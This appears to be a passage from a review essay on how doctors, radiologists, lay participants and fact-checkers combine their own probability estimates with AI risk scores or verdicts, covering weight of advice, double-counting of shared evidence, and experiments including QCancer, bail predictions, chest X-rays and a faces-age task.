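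In the opposite case, the doctor knows everything the calculator used and something else, such as a recent colonoscopy that found nothing. The shared evidence supports 40%, and the colonoscopy lowered her estimate to 20%. The model's odds equal the odds from the shared evidence, so they cancel out and she should stay at 20%. The right weight of advice is 0 here and 1 in the previous case, although the two estimates are the same in both.

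### The case for averaging

A doctor can read a patient's age and symptoms as well as QCancer can, but she may not know what they imply, because she hasn't studied the records that show how often such people have cancer. If she and the calculator both make mistakes in interpreting the same facts, averaging their answers is a good way to reduce the error.

Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, set out this argument mathematically. A person and an advisor each estimate a quantity, such as the distance between two cities. Their errors are independent, follow a normal distribution and have no tendency to be too high or too low. The best weight on the advice is:

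weight of advice = variance of the person's errors ÷ (variance of the person's errors + variance of the advisor's errors)

If the person's and the advisor's errors are independent and average zero, the variance of each is its average squared error. When the two are equally accurate, the best weight on the advisor's estimate is 0.5, and the average has half the error variance of either estimate. When the person's error variance is three times the advisor's, the best weight is 0.75. A plain average is more accurate than the person's own estimate as long as the advisor's error variance is less than three times the person's.

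People don't know these variances, but moderate mistakes about them do limited harm. Suppose a person and her advisor are equally accurate, but she believes the advisor's error variance is three times her own. She gives the advice a weight of 0.25, which reduces her error variance by 37.5%, compared with 50% for a plain average. If she had used only the estimate she thought better, she would have kept her own and gained nothing.

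The argument for averaging applies to a risk score when the doctor's estimate and the score are based on the same facts. Both are then estimates of the probability those facts support, and their errors are measured against that probability rather than the outcome, which is either 0 or 1. The argument doesn't apply to the doctor at 80% if the model uses a blood test she hasn't seen. Her estimate and the model's score can each be exactly right given the evidence behind it, so averaging has no errors to cancel.

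Easwaran and colleagues reach a similar view about two weather forecasters who study the same data. Each is 75% sure she has read the data correctly, and both know the data support either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain. One forecaster leans toward 60% and says 55%, while the other leans toward 40% and says 45%. When they compare notes, they should both settle on the average, 50%. If both had said 55%, they should go up to 58%. Their agreement makes it more likely that they have read the data correctly, but it can't justify an estimate above 60%, the highest chance the data might support.

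Shared evidence sometimes justifies larger movements than these. Christensen also describes friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. They all see the same total, which determines the answer, and they make arithmetic mistakes independently. Easwaran and colleagues recommend multiplying the odds here, just as they do for people with separate evidence. When a doctor and an AI look at the same X-ray, their agreement is strong evidence if the image clearly shows a fracture to anyone who looks in the right place, but it adds much less if the image is too blurred to show whether there is a fracture.

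### What it costs to ignore the overlap

If a person's evidence overlaps with the model's but she treats the two as independent, she counts the shared evidence twice. This error is called signal-dependence neglect. Amin and colleagues call it "correlation neglect" and cite evidence that radiologists make it. They use a mathematical model to show when the error is bad enough that the person would do better without the AI.

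In the model, the world contains many small clues about an unknown quantity, all equally informative. The person has some of them and the AI has others, and each reports an average of its own. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. She knows how reliable she and the AI are, but she combines the two as if they had no clues in common. Her average squared error is then:

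error = 1 ÷ T + 2 × overlap × A ÷ T²

A is the amount of information the AI has. T is the total amount of information she thinks she has, which is the sum of what she knew at the start, her own clues, and the AI's information. The first term is the error she would have if her clues and the AI's were independent, as she assumes, and the second is the error added by their overlap.

For example, suppose her starting knowledge is worth 10 clues, she has 10 more of her own, and the AI has only two. Her error without the AI is 1 ÷ 20, which the table scales to 100.

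| AI's clues that she already has | Error if she ignores the overlap | Error if she allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| 1 of 2 | 99.2 | 97.4 |
| 2 of 2 | 107.4 | 100 |

If both of the AI's clues are new to the person using it, seeing its estimate reduces her error by about 9%. If she already has both, seeing it increases her error by about 7%, because she gives them twice the weight they deserve. Amin and colleagues prove that when less than half of the AI's information overlaps with hers, seeing its estimate always helps on average, even though she ignores the overlap. When more than half overlaps, it helps only if the AI has enough information to make up for the double counting. For example, seeing the estimate of an AI with 10 clues, six of which she already had, would reduce her error by about 7%.

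In the model, the overlap stays about the same as the AI improves, provided the AI draws its extra clues at random from the same kinds of source. The overlap could fall if the AI gained access to a new kind of source, such as a different type of scan.

The model is purely theoretical, and the person in it estimates a normally distributed quantity rather than a yes-or-no event, so the one-half threshold may not apply exactly to risk scores. The model also assumes that her only mistake is ignoring the overlap. That mistake is enough to make a sufficiently well-informed AI more accurate alone than with her help. If she allowed for the overlap correctly, her final estimates would be at least as accurate on average as the AI's, however good the AI became.

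## Which way do people's estimates move in practice?

People who change their estimate after seeing a risk score nearly always move toward it. In a study of family doctors by Pálfi and colleagues, only nine of 3,140 estimates ended up further from the QCancer score than they started. No doctor moved away from the score more than six times.

An average weight of advice wouldn't reveal moves away from the score, because clipping makes them look like no move at all. Pálfi and colleagues counted nine such moves separately in their study of doctors, so at most nine of the 106 weights they clipped were negative. The other 97 or more came from doctors who moved past the score.

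The fact that people rarely move away from the model's score doesn't show whether they can follow the odds rule. Under that rule, a doctor whose estimate is 80% should sometimes raise it after seeing a score of 70%, but only if she and the model have separate evidence. Pálfi and colleagues limited the patient descriptions to facts that QCancer takes into account, so the doctors had no additional information about a patient and no good reason to move away from the score. A proper test would give the person and the model different evidence, state the base rate, and include cases where the person's own estimate lies between the score and the right answer. None of the experiments with QCancer, COMPAS or the Pennsylvania offenders had that design.

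For *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021) recruited more than 1,100 people online for tasks such as naming the city in a photograph or spotting sarcasm in a comment. Participants placed a slider between two possible answers, saw advice on the same scale, and could then move the slider again. The researchers let the weight of advice run from −5 to 5, so the range included moves away from the advice and moves past it. They counted an answer as changed only if the slider moved by at least the width of its knob, 3.5% of the scale. By that standard, people changed between 34% and 54.5% of their answers, depending on the task.

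### When the AI gives a verdict instead of a number

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process, here whatever produces the AI's advice), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid recorded 60,252 pairs of initial and final estimates. Their 377 participants, all US residents, each viewed 160 photographs of faces and used a slider to give the probability that each person was over 21 when photographed. A message from an "AI Assistant" then appeared, reading either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could change their estimate. A bonus depended on one randomly drawn estimate, equally likely to be initial or final.

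Participants saw the model's verdict but not its risk score. The model calculated a probability of being over 21 for each face, and the verdict was "Over 21" whenever that probability exceeded 50%. Someone who estimated 30% and then read "More likely Over 21" had no number to compare with her own. Weight of advice can't be calculated here, because it depends on the gap between a person's first estimate and the number she is shown. The data show only whether people moved in the direction of the verdict, and how far.

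Kovach and colleagues report that 98.1% of responses were consistent with the verdict, but that figure includes the 78.6% of estimates that people left unchanged. The 1.9% of responses that went against the verdict make up about 9% of the 21.4% that people changed, a far larger share than among the family doctors.

These contrary changes averaged roughly 20 percentage points each, too large to be just slips of the hand. Across all responses, estimates moved by an average of 7.8 points in either direction, and by 7.0 points toward the verdict once movements against it are subtracted. Movements against the verdict therefore account for half the difference, or about 0.4 points of the average, and they came from only 1.9% of responses.

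How far people moved depended on how strongly the verdict contradicted them.

| Initial estimate (chance of being over 21) | Verdict | Average movement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or lower | Under 21 | about 1 point or less |
| 10% or lower | Over 21 | up 29 points |
| 40% to 50% | Over 21 | up 8 points |
| 50% to 60% | Under 21 | down 8 points |
| 90% or higher | Under 21 | down 20 points |
| 90% or higher | Over 21 | about 1 point or less |

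The researchers also estimated where movement stops by fitting a sloping line that turns flat at a point determined by the data. Average movement ended at an initial estimate of 62% after "More likely Over 21" and at 31% after "More likely Under 21". Participants who started at 55% already thought the person was more likely over 21, but they still tended to go up a little when the AI gave the same answer, while those who started at 70% on average did not.

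These thresholds describe the group better than they describe individuals. When Kovach and colleagues analysed each participant separately, only 46.7% had a clear threshold for both verdicts, and 32 of the 377 never changed an estimate.

Telling people how accurate the AI was made little difference to the pattern. Half of the participants read that it was right about 76% of the time and saw how often it was right for people over and under 21. Their thresholds were 59% and about 31%, compared with 64% and 31% for participants without this information.

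Rejecting one verdict doesn't seem to have made people less likely to respond to the next. Participants who held an extreme estimate and barely moved it after a contradicting verdict changed their next estimate only 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% otherwise. But most of these cases came from people who rarely change their estimates. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, rounds and faces' verdicts, the drop was less than one percentage point and could easily have been chance.

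### Why the pattern is hard to reconcile with Bayes' theorem

Evidence that triples the odds raises a probability of 5% to about 14%, one of 50% to 75%, and one of 95% to about 98%, so the change is largest in the middle. But when the verdict contradicted them, the participants moved extreme estimates much further than estimates near the middle.

The AI's verdict was "More likely Over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who weren't, so this verdict should multiply a participant's odds by 82.5 ÷ 30 = 2.75. Participants who started at 10% or lower had an average initial estimate of 2.5%. Multiplying those odds by 2.75 gives 6.6%, but their average final estimate was 31.8%, equivalent to multiplying the odds by 18. A participant who started at 45% should have gone up to 69%, but the average movement of 8 points would take her only to 53%, equivalent to multiplying the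 odds by 1.4.

This doesn't prove that the large movements were mistakes. The calculation assumes the initial estimates were accurate, but people were on the right side of 50% only 61.8% of the time before they saw a verdict. Suppose 30% of the faces people put at 2.5% belonged to someone over 21. Someone who knew this about her own estimates should end at 54% after reading "More likely Over 21", so a final estimate of 32% would be too low.

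The calculation also treats the verdict as independent of what the participant saw, although she and the AI looked at the same photograph. Kovach and colleagues accept that without this assumption, Bayes' theorem is compatible with almost any response. Any change from an estimate strictly between 0% and 100% can be justified by some belief about how the AI's verdicts depend on what the participant saw. The theorem still rules out any movement from exactly 0% or 100%, and the researchers count the large movements from extreme estimates as evidence against that prediction. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a participant who pushes the slider to the end may mean only "almost certainly".

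To account for the actual overlap, a more useful check replaces the AI's overall record with its record at each level of the participants' own estimates. Bayes' theorem then predicted people's final estimates only slightly better, with the average squared error falling from 0.0548 to 0.0530. The best-fitting models had errors of about 0.033.

### Three models of the revisions

Kovach and colleagues compared three formulas for how people get from the initial estimate to the final one. The quasi-Bayesian model keeps the odds rule but lets people give too much or too little weight to each part, much like the formula that Rastogi and colleagues used. With the values that fit the data best, it is:

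final odds = (initial odds)^0.78 × (factor for the verdict)^0.51 × 1.15

The factor is 2.75 for "Over 21" and 0.25 for "Under 21", and the 1.15 is a slight general lean toward "over 21".

The contraction rule, which Ke, Wu and Zhao proposed in 2024, uses probabilities instead of odds. The person acts as if each verdict stood for one particular probability and moves their own estimate a fixed share of the way to it. In the fitted rule, people move 30% of the way to 85% after "Over 21" and 23% of the way to 14% after "Under 21".

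Weighted inertial updating, from a 2025 paper by Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, starts from the idea that people change their minds as little as the advice allows. "More likely Over 21" fits any probability from 50% to 100%. A person already in that range stays where she is. A person below it looks to the nearest probability that fits, which is 50%, and moves part of the way there:

final estimate = 0.44 × initial estimate + 0.56 × 50%

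A more flexible version lets people read the verdict more strictly. Its fitted range for "Over 21" starts at 68%, its range for "Under 21" ends at 41%, and people move 41% of the way to the nearest edge.

The table applies each formula to three people who read "More likely Over 21". The last column shows how much of the predictable variation in people's final estimates each model captures, where 0% means the model predicts no better than assuming nobody changes their estimate.

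| Model | From 2.5% | From 45% | From 95% | Fitted values | Variation captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' theorem, independent evidence | 7% | 69% | 98% | none | – |
| Quasi-Bayesian | 10% | 62% | 95% | 3 | 42% |
| Contraction rule | 27% | 57% | 92% | 4 | 91% |
| Inertial, edge at 50% | 29% | 48% | 95% | 1 | 91% |
| Inertial, flexible edges | 29% | 54% | 95% | 3 | 95% |
| Participants' average | 32% | about 53% | about 95% | – | – |

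The flexible inertial model fits best. It also had the lowest error in all 100 tests in which the researchers fitted the models to 70% of the data and predicted the rest. The simple inertial model does almost as well with a single fitted value. The contraction rule oddly predicts that a person at 95% will go down to 92% when the AI agrees with her.

No single model fit every participant best. When Kovach and colleagues fitted the models to each person separately, the flexible inertial model was best for 32.4% of people and the quasi-Bayesian model for 32.1%. When only those two were compared, the flexible inertial model was better for 62.3%.

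The inertial models also describe average changes better than individual ones. The simple version predicts that people will revise their estimate whenever the AI's verdict contradicts it. Initial estimates were on the same side of 50% as the verdict in 62.5% of responses, so the model predicts revisions in more than a third of responses. People revised their estimate in only 21.4%. Even if every revision followed a contradiction, people kept their estimate in more than 40% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. (Kovach and colleagues consider the rate of unchanged estimates compatible with the model, but they compare it with a much wider range, 55.7% to 85%, based only on how accurate the people and the AI were.) The average rise of 29 points therefore probably combines many people who stayed near 2.5% with others who moved much further, like the doctors who either kept their own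 estimate or adopted the calculator's.

For a numerical risk score, the inertial model predicts a constant weight of advice. A score of 80% fits only one probability, so the person moves a fixed share of the way to 80%. Large movements from extreme estimates that the score contradicts then follow from distance alone, because a person who starts at 2.5% is 77.5 points from the score and a person who starts at 45% is only 35 points away. Kovach and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which radiologists saw an AI's probabilities, and found suggestive signs of the same pattern when those probabilities were above 66% or below 33%.

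### Raising an estimate and lowering it

In the faces experiment, people seemed to respond more to an "Over 21" verdict than to an "Under 21" verdict. When the AI's verdict contradicted their estimates, participants near 0% went up by 29 points, while those near 100% came down by 20. Both groups had almost the whole scale to move across, so a lack of room can't explain the difference. The quality of the verdicts can't explain it either, because "Under 21" was right 80.0% of the time and "Over 21" only 73.3%.

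Participants believed the reverse. Asked afterwards, those without information about the AI thought it was right 65.1% of the time when its verdict was "Over 21" and 58.3% when it was "Under 21". Those with information also gave the higher figure for "Over 21", 70.9% against 62.2%. People may have moved further towards "Over 21" because they trusted that verdict more. Being over 21 is also not a harm, so the result is weak evidence on whether doctors raise a cancer risk estimate more readily than they lower it.

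Upward and downward movements on a risk scale are hard to compare because most risks start near the bottom. A doctor who starts at 20% might go up to 28% for one patient and down to 12% for another, moving 8 points each time. But the rise covers a tenth of the 80 points above her starting estimate, while the fall covers two fifths of the 20 points below it. In odds, the rise multiplies her estimate by 1.56 and the fall divides it by 1.83. Whether she responds equally to good and bad news therefore depends on which measure is used.

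Two papers from 2026 report asymmetric updating, but neither tests whether people raise their estimates more readily than they lower them. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) concerns AI systems that estimate a patient's risk as new evidence arrives. Worsening evidence changed their estimates more than matched improving evidence did. For moderate and strong evidence, the asymmetry remained after the researchers divided each change by how far the estimate could have moved in that direction. Strong worsening evidence produced the larger proportional change in 66.8% of comparisons, and strong improving evidence did in 27.5%. The same correction would suit studies of doctors, though the result may not apply to them.

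In *I Drift Away Therefore I Am In Decisional Conflict*, Wohlschlegel, Jaki and colleagues (2026) use "asymmetric" to mean a difference between human and algorithmic advice. They tracked the mouse movements of 50 participants over 900 decisions. When participants relied on human advice, their mouse paths strayed more and their responses took longer, which the researchers interpret as more extensive updating of beliefs. The pattern was the opposite for algorithmic advice. Mouse movement is an indirect measure of updating, though. A straying path could reflect hesitation between two options in someone whose probability estimate barely changes, and someone who accepts a number at once may move the mouse quickly and in a straight line.

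For people and numerical risk scores, the best comparison comes from Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*. They recruited 554 people through Mechanical Turk to predict whether defendants would be arrested or miss a court date if released before trial. Each participant read 25 profiles and chose a probability from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. One group saw only the profiles, and the other also saw a risk score from a model that the researchers had built. The measure of influence is like the weight of advice, except that it compares group averages for each defendant:

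influence = (average with score − average without score) ÷ (risk score − average without score)

The average influence was 0.61, and it did not differ significantly between scores above and below the predictions people made without a score. Downward changes were about twice as large as upward ones, at 14 points compared with about 7, but the lower scores were also further from people's own predictions, by 25 points on average compared with 11 for the higher scores. An analysis that ignored these distances would have suggested that people are much readier to lower their estimates than to raise them.

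The study by Pálfi and colleagues provides little evidence about direction, because its main analysis counted every movement toward the calculator's result as positive, whether the doctor's estimate rose or fell.

### The defendant's race

Upward and downward influence were similar overall, but upward influence differed by race. When the score was lower than people's unaided predictions, its influence was almost the same for black and white defendants, at 0.61 and 0.60. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 0.02 to 0.25, so its size is very uncertain. Predictions rose by 7.5 points for black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, but this difference was not statistically significant when Green and Chen compared averages for each defendant.

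The gap can't account for this, since the higher scores were on average 11 points above people's predictions for both races. Part of the effect seems to come from facts that are more common among the black defendants in the data. Scores that were higher than a participant's own prediction had more influence when the defendant had more previous convictions. The model had already used those convictions to calculate the score, so participants may have counted them twice. But race was still associated with influence after the researchers controlled for such facts.

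Green and Chen repeated the comparison later that year with 1,156 people and 300 defendants. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* reports that the difference was much larger when participants simply saw the score beside the profile. Scores higher than people's unaided predictions had an influence of 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. Lower scores had more influence for white defendants, but these differences were smaller and mostly not significant.

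Another group gave their own prediction before they saw the score, and the racial difference for higher scores in this group was only 0.07. The two groups' figures are not quite comparable, because the researchers measured this group's movement from each person's own first answer and the other group's from the average answer of people who never saw a score. Any bias already in a person's first answer would not appear in their measured movement. A cruder measure avoids this problem by comparing final predictions with the score itself. On that measure too, the racial difference was smaller among people who answered first, at 0.6 percentage points compared with 2.3 in the other group.

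All of these participants were lay people working online, so these experiments can't show whether judges respond to race in the same way.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

The consequences of a mistake should affect what a doctor does about a risk, not how large she thinks it is. Suppose missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. She should then refer anyone whose risk is above 5%, because at 5% the expected harms are equal (0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1). This threshold already accounts for the greater harm of a missed cancer, so she has no reason to write down 10% when she believes 5%.

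People may let their fear of a particular error influence their probability estimates. A doctor who dreads missing a cancer might move her estimate up toward a higher score more readily than down toward a lower one. A judge who worries about being blamed for a crime by someone he released might do the same.

There is little direct evidence on which way people's estimates move. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) raises a related concern that risk scores might make people more attentive to reducing risk at the expense of other values. In the abstract of a 2020 talk at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, titled *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Chen reports that participants who saw risk scores became more risk-averse. That finding concerns how people turn a risk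 into a decision about release or a loan, so their probability estimates could have stayed the same.

The experiments that did collect probabilities were poorly suited to finding such an effect. Participants in Green and Chen's 2019 experiment earned more for accurate predictions, under a rule that penalised an estimate 20 points too high as much, on average, as one 20 points too low. The faces experiment used a similar rule. Such rules are the right way to get honest estimates, but they remove the unequal stakes that doctors and judges face.

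### Changes that would have happened anyway

People don't always give the same estimate twice. A doctor who puts a patient's risk at 20% today might say 30% tomorrow, whether or not she sees a model's score. If she happens to see a score of 40% in between, the change looks like a weight of advice of 0.5, even if the score had no effect on her.

Random variation alone can make a person's estimates move in the direction of the score more often than away from it. Suppose a doctor's estimates for one patient vary at random around 30%, and the score is also 30%. If her first estimate is 20%, her next is more likely to be higher than lower, and if her first is 40%, her next is more likely to be lower. Over many such pairs, three quarters of her changes would go in the direction of the score, even though she had never seen it. Her changes would split evenly between the two directions only if the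 score were well outside the range of her estimates.

The size of this false pull depends on how much her answers vary. If the weight comes from a least-squares fit, it is:

apparent weight = variance of her answers ÷ (variance of her answers + average squared distance from her usual answer to the score)

If her answers have a standard deviation of 5 points and the score is typically 15 points from her usual answer, the apparent weight is 25 ÷ (25 + 225) = 0.1. If the standard deviation is 15 points, the apparent weight is 0.5, which is more than most studies report for people who did see the advice.

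Chance can't explain much of how the family doctors revised their estimates. They saw their first answer on the screen and typed the new one straight away, so their mood had little time to change. They also changed roughly 2,080 of the estimates that had differed from the score. If those changes had been random, at least a quarter of them, or about 520, would have moved away from the score, but only nine responses ended further from it.

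The faces experiment is less clear-cut. Random changes are about equally likely to go with the verdict or against it. If all the changes against the verdict were random, then random changes would also explain about 1.9% of responses that moved with it. In another 17.6% of responses, people would have moved with the verdict for some other reason. So the verdicts did influence people, but the large movements from extreme estimates are harder to interpret, because someone who hastily put a face at 2% may correct herself on a second look, usually upward.

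Extreme estimates hardly changed when the verdict agreed with them, which suggests that a second look alone doesn't produce such corrections. But people have more reason to look again after reading that the AI disagrees with them, and participants did tend to take longer when the verdict contradicted them. Some of the 29-point rise may therefore come from what they noticed in the photograph the second time, with the verdict only prompting them to look.

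A control group would separate these effects. Its members would give an estimate, see it again after the same delay, and answer a second time without seeing a score. Researchers could match each member with the score they would have seen, calculate a weight in the usual way, and subtract it from the main group's weight. For the faces experiment, another group could read a message that only asked them to check their answer. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt included a group without advice when they studied estimates of flying distances, but neither the doctors' study nor the faces experiment had such a group.

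A control group also has to be large enough. In Green and Chen's first experiment, about 12 people without the score judged each defendant. If individual predictions for the same defendant have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 12 will typically differ by nearly 6 points from the average a very large group would give. That is over half the average 11-point gap between the control group's predictions and the higher scores. Defendants whose control average happened to be too low are more likely to be counted as having a "higher" score, and people who saw that score will then seem to have raised their predictions even if they ignored it. This error should not differ systematically by race, but it makes the figures for small gaps less reliable, and the racial difference in influence appeared only among defendants whose score was about 10 points above the control group's prediction.

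## Do people give the score too much weight or too little?

A doctor who starts at 20%, sees a risk score of 40% and ends at 30% has a weight of advice of 0.5. That measures how far she moved toward the score, but not whether she moved the right amount. To judge that, we need to know what share of patients have the disease among those she would put at 20% and the model would put at 40%. If more than 30% of them have it, she gave the score too little weight, and if fewer do, she gave it too much.

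Researchers can estimate this benchmark from many cases with known outcomes if they have the person's estimate and the model's score for each. The person must make the estimate before seeing the score, or it will already contain some of the model's information. The benchmark also has to vary between cases, because a score deserves more weight when it adds more to what the doctor knows. Without such a benchmark, researchers can't tell whether the family doctors' average weight of 0.54 on the QCancer score was too high or too low. The lack of a benchmark also makes it hard to settle the dispute over whether following a model's predictions counts as "anchoring bias".

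### Radiologists and chest X-rays

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind for 227 professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (first issued in 2023, revised in August 2026). The radiologists read chest X-rays from Stanford's health system, used a slider to give the probability of each condition, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a patch of lung that looks white because something other than air fills it) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

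The radiologists saw every patient's X-ray. For some patients they also saw an AI's probabilities, the clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model that was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and was never given clinical histories.

The researchers used three designs:

| Radiologists | Patients each | How they saw the patients |
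|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 | Each patient once, with 15 patients in each of the four conditions |
| 33 | 60 | Each patient four times, once in each condition, at least two weeks apart |
| 35 | 50 | Each patient first without the AI, then with it |

When no radiologist sees the same patient twice, memory can't affect the comparison between conditions. The benchmark requires the same radiologist's judgments of the same patient with and without the AI, which the repeated readings provide.

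Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai to read every case with its clinical history. They counted a condition as present if the panel's average probability was above 50%, so accuracy in this study means agreement with the panel.

By that standard, the AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at telling patients with a condition from patients without it. When the radiologists saw its scores, the average distance between their estimates and the AI's fell from 21 percentage points to about 17, but their estimates did not get more accurate on average. Without the AI's scores or the clinical history, their estimates were on average 22.6 points from the panel's verdict (counting "present" as 100% and "absent" as 0%). The AI's scores raised this error by 0.3 points, a difference that could easily be chance. The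 clinical history lowered it by 0.9 points, so the radiologists could use some kinds of extra information.

The AI's lead over the radiologists depends on which panel sets the standard. When the researchers used the opinions of the other radiologists in the experiment as the standard, the AI beat only 43% or 48% of the radiologists, depending on whether those colleagues had seen the clinical history. By these standards, seeing the AI's scores made the radiologists' estimates slightly worse, by 0.8 or 1.9 points.

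The average also combines effects in opposite directions. Seeing the AI's score brought the radiologists closer to the panel when the score was below 20%, but took them further away when it was between about 20% and 60%. In that range, they also made more wrong decisions about follow-up.

Agarwal and colleagues report a similar pattern when cases are grouped by the radiologists' own estimates. The AI made radiologists more accurate when they were unsure without it, and less accurate when they had put the probability below 20%. Some of this would probably happen without AI, because unusually low estimates tend to rise on a second reading. That makes them less accurate, since most patients don't have the condition. Grouping cases by the AI's score avoids this problem, because the score doesn't depend on how the radiologist happened to read the image.

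The measure of accuracy can also make a justified change in a radiologist's estimate look like a loss of accuracy. Suppose 30% of a group of patients have the condition. A radiologist who says 10% for all of them is off by 34 points on average (0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 10), while one who gives the correct 30% is off by 42 (0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 30). To show that the radiologists had made mistakes, the researchers therefore had to compare them with simulated readers who combined the same evidence in other ways.

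### How two mistakes can cancel out

For this they used an equation much like the one Rastogi and colleagues used for predictions about students:

final odds = (own odds)^d × (evidence from the AI)^b

The radiologist's own odds come from the estimate she makes without the AI. An ideal radiologist has b = d = 1 and uses a factor for the AI's evidence that takes into account what she already knows.

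Automation neglect means that b is smaller than d, so the radiologist gives the AI's evidence less weight than her own. Signal-dependence neglect means that she uses the factor that would be right if her evidence and the AI's were independent, although both come from the same X-ray.

To find the correct factor, the researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict the panel's verdict from the radiologists' unaided estimates and the AI's scores. They also used other radiologists' readings of the same patient to reduce the effect of chance variation in any one estimate.

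The equation fitted the data much better when it assumed that radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own. The estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence (b) and 0.88 for the radiologist's own (d). With a weight of 0.26, a score that should triple a radiologist's odds raises them by only about a third.

To see the combined effect of these mistakes, suppose 15% of patients have the condition and a radiologist gives each of two patients a 10% chance of having it.

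The first patient's X-ray looks clear, and the evidence available to both the radiologist and the AI supports a probability of 5%. The radiologist says 10% because the patient has a cough. The AI gives a score of 2% because it picks up further reassuring detail.

The second patient's X-ray shows a shadow that would support an estimate of 50% on its own. The radiologist estimates 10% because the clinical history suggests the shadow is an old scar. The AI gives 40% because it detects the same shadow and also a slightly reassuring feature.

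| How she combines the evidence | Clear X-ray, AI at 2% | Shadow, AI at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 4% | 7% |
| With automation neglect only | 8% | 9% |
| With signal-dependence neglect only | 1% | 30% |
| With both | 6% | 14% |

(The table uses 0.26 as the weight on the AI in the rows with automation neglect, and gives her own evidence its full weight throughout.)

For the clear X-ray, treating the AI's score as independent makes it look more reassuring than it is. Giving the score too little weight has the opposite effect. She ends at 6%, which is closer to the correct 4% than her starting estimate was.

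In the shadow example, the radiologist should lower her estimate, because the score of 40% is below the 50% that the shadow alone would support. But 40% is well above the base rate of 15%, so if she forgets that she has already considered the shadow, she treats the score as a reason to raise her estimate. Automation neglect makes this error smaller, since she goes up to 14% instead of 30%, but she still moves in the wrong direction.

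In the real data, radiologists raised their estimates on average when the AI's score was between 20% and 60%, while an ideal reader would have lowered them. Simulated readers whose only error was giving the AI too little weight became more accurate at all scores, even on the measure with the quirk. Simulated readers became less accurate at middle scores only when they also ignored the overlap.

The researchers then sorted the radiologists' assessments by what happens if one wrongly treats the AI's evidence as independent.

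| How the AI's evidence then appears | Share of assessments | Change in distance from the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no stronger than it should be | 25.1% | 9.5 points closer |
| Right direction, but too strong | 52.4% | 3.2 points further away |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | 4.2 points further away |

Weighted by their shares, these changes average about 0.2 points further from the panel, because smaller losses in the rest of the assessments cancel out a large gain in a quarter of them. Where the evidence seemed to point the wrong way, an ideal reader would have ended 8.5 points closer to the panel. The caution about second readings applies here too, because the sorting depends partly on the radiologists' unaided estimates.

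### Why giving the AI too little weight does no harm by itself

A radiologist who gives the AI's score too little weight can miss some of its benefit, but her estimate can't cross her decision threshold unless the correct estimate crosses it too. Suppose she recommends follow-up whenever she thinks the probability is above one third, which is roughly the threshold implied by these radiologists' decisions. She starts at 25%, and the correct estimate after seeing the score is 45%. If she stops at 30%, she makes the same decision as she would have without the AI. If she stops at 38%, she changes her decision, correctly, because 45% is also above the threshold.

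Signal-dependence neglect, by contrast, can push a person's estimate past a threshold that the correct estimate does not reach. In the example with the shadow, this could happen because she raises her estimate when she should lower it. Amin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their theoretical model of overlapping evidence.

The proof that automation neglect is harmless holds only if the radiologist gives her own evidence exactly its full weight (d = 1), but the estimated weight was 0.88. At that weight, a radiologist at 32% would move to 34%, crossing the one-third threshold, even if the AI's score contained no information. This effect is small compared with the errors from ignoring the overlap.

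The size of the automation neglect is less certain than the weights of 0.26 and 0.88 suggest. The researchers repeated the analysis after recalibrating the radiologists' own estimates, so that among cases given a 20% estimate, the panel had found the condition in 20%. The weights were then nearly equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist. The equation that left out the overlap was still the best of the three they tried. The evidence for signal-dependence neglect therefore seems firmer than the evidence that radiologists give the AI less weight than their own estimates.

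The equation also doesn't show what the radiologists were thinking. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of the AI. For instance, the AI's scores seem to have been too high. They averaged about 31% in the design where each patient appeared once, while the panel found each of the two main conditions in only about 15% of cases. A radiologist who took a score of 40% at face value would have raised her estimate too far even if she had combined the evidence perfectly.

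With the AI, 48% of the radiologists improved on average and the rest did not. Experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict who would benefit. But Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found that radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more.

Later evidence from a hospital system suggests that reluctance to follow an AI can fade. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as they began using an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs, over more than 100,000 scans. They rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but 12% by the second year. They may have learned how reliable the AI was, or they may have started checking it less carefully. The rate of agreement can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't measure whether the flags were right.

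### Fact-checkers who trusted themselves too much

Another experiment also found that people underused an AI, but for a different reason. In July 2024, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) asked 1,501 US adults to judge 30 statements each. The statements came from a database of claims based on Wikipedia, and about 65% were true. Participants saw the probability that GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, gave to each statement being true. They could search the web before giving their own probability, and they learned the correct answer afterwards. The researchers had calibrated the AI's scores and told participants so.

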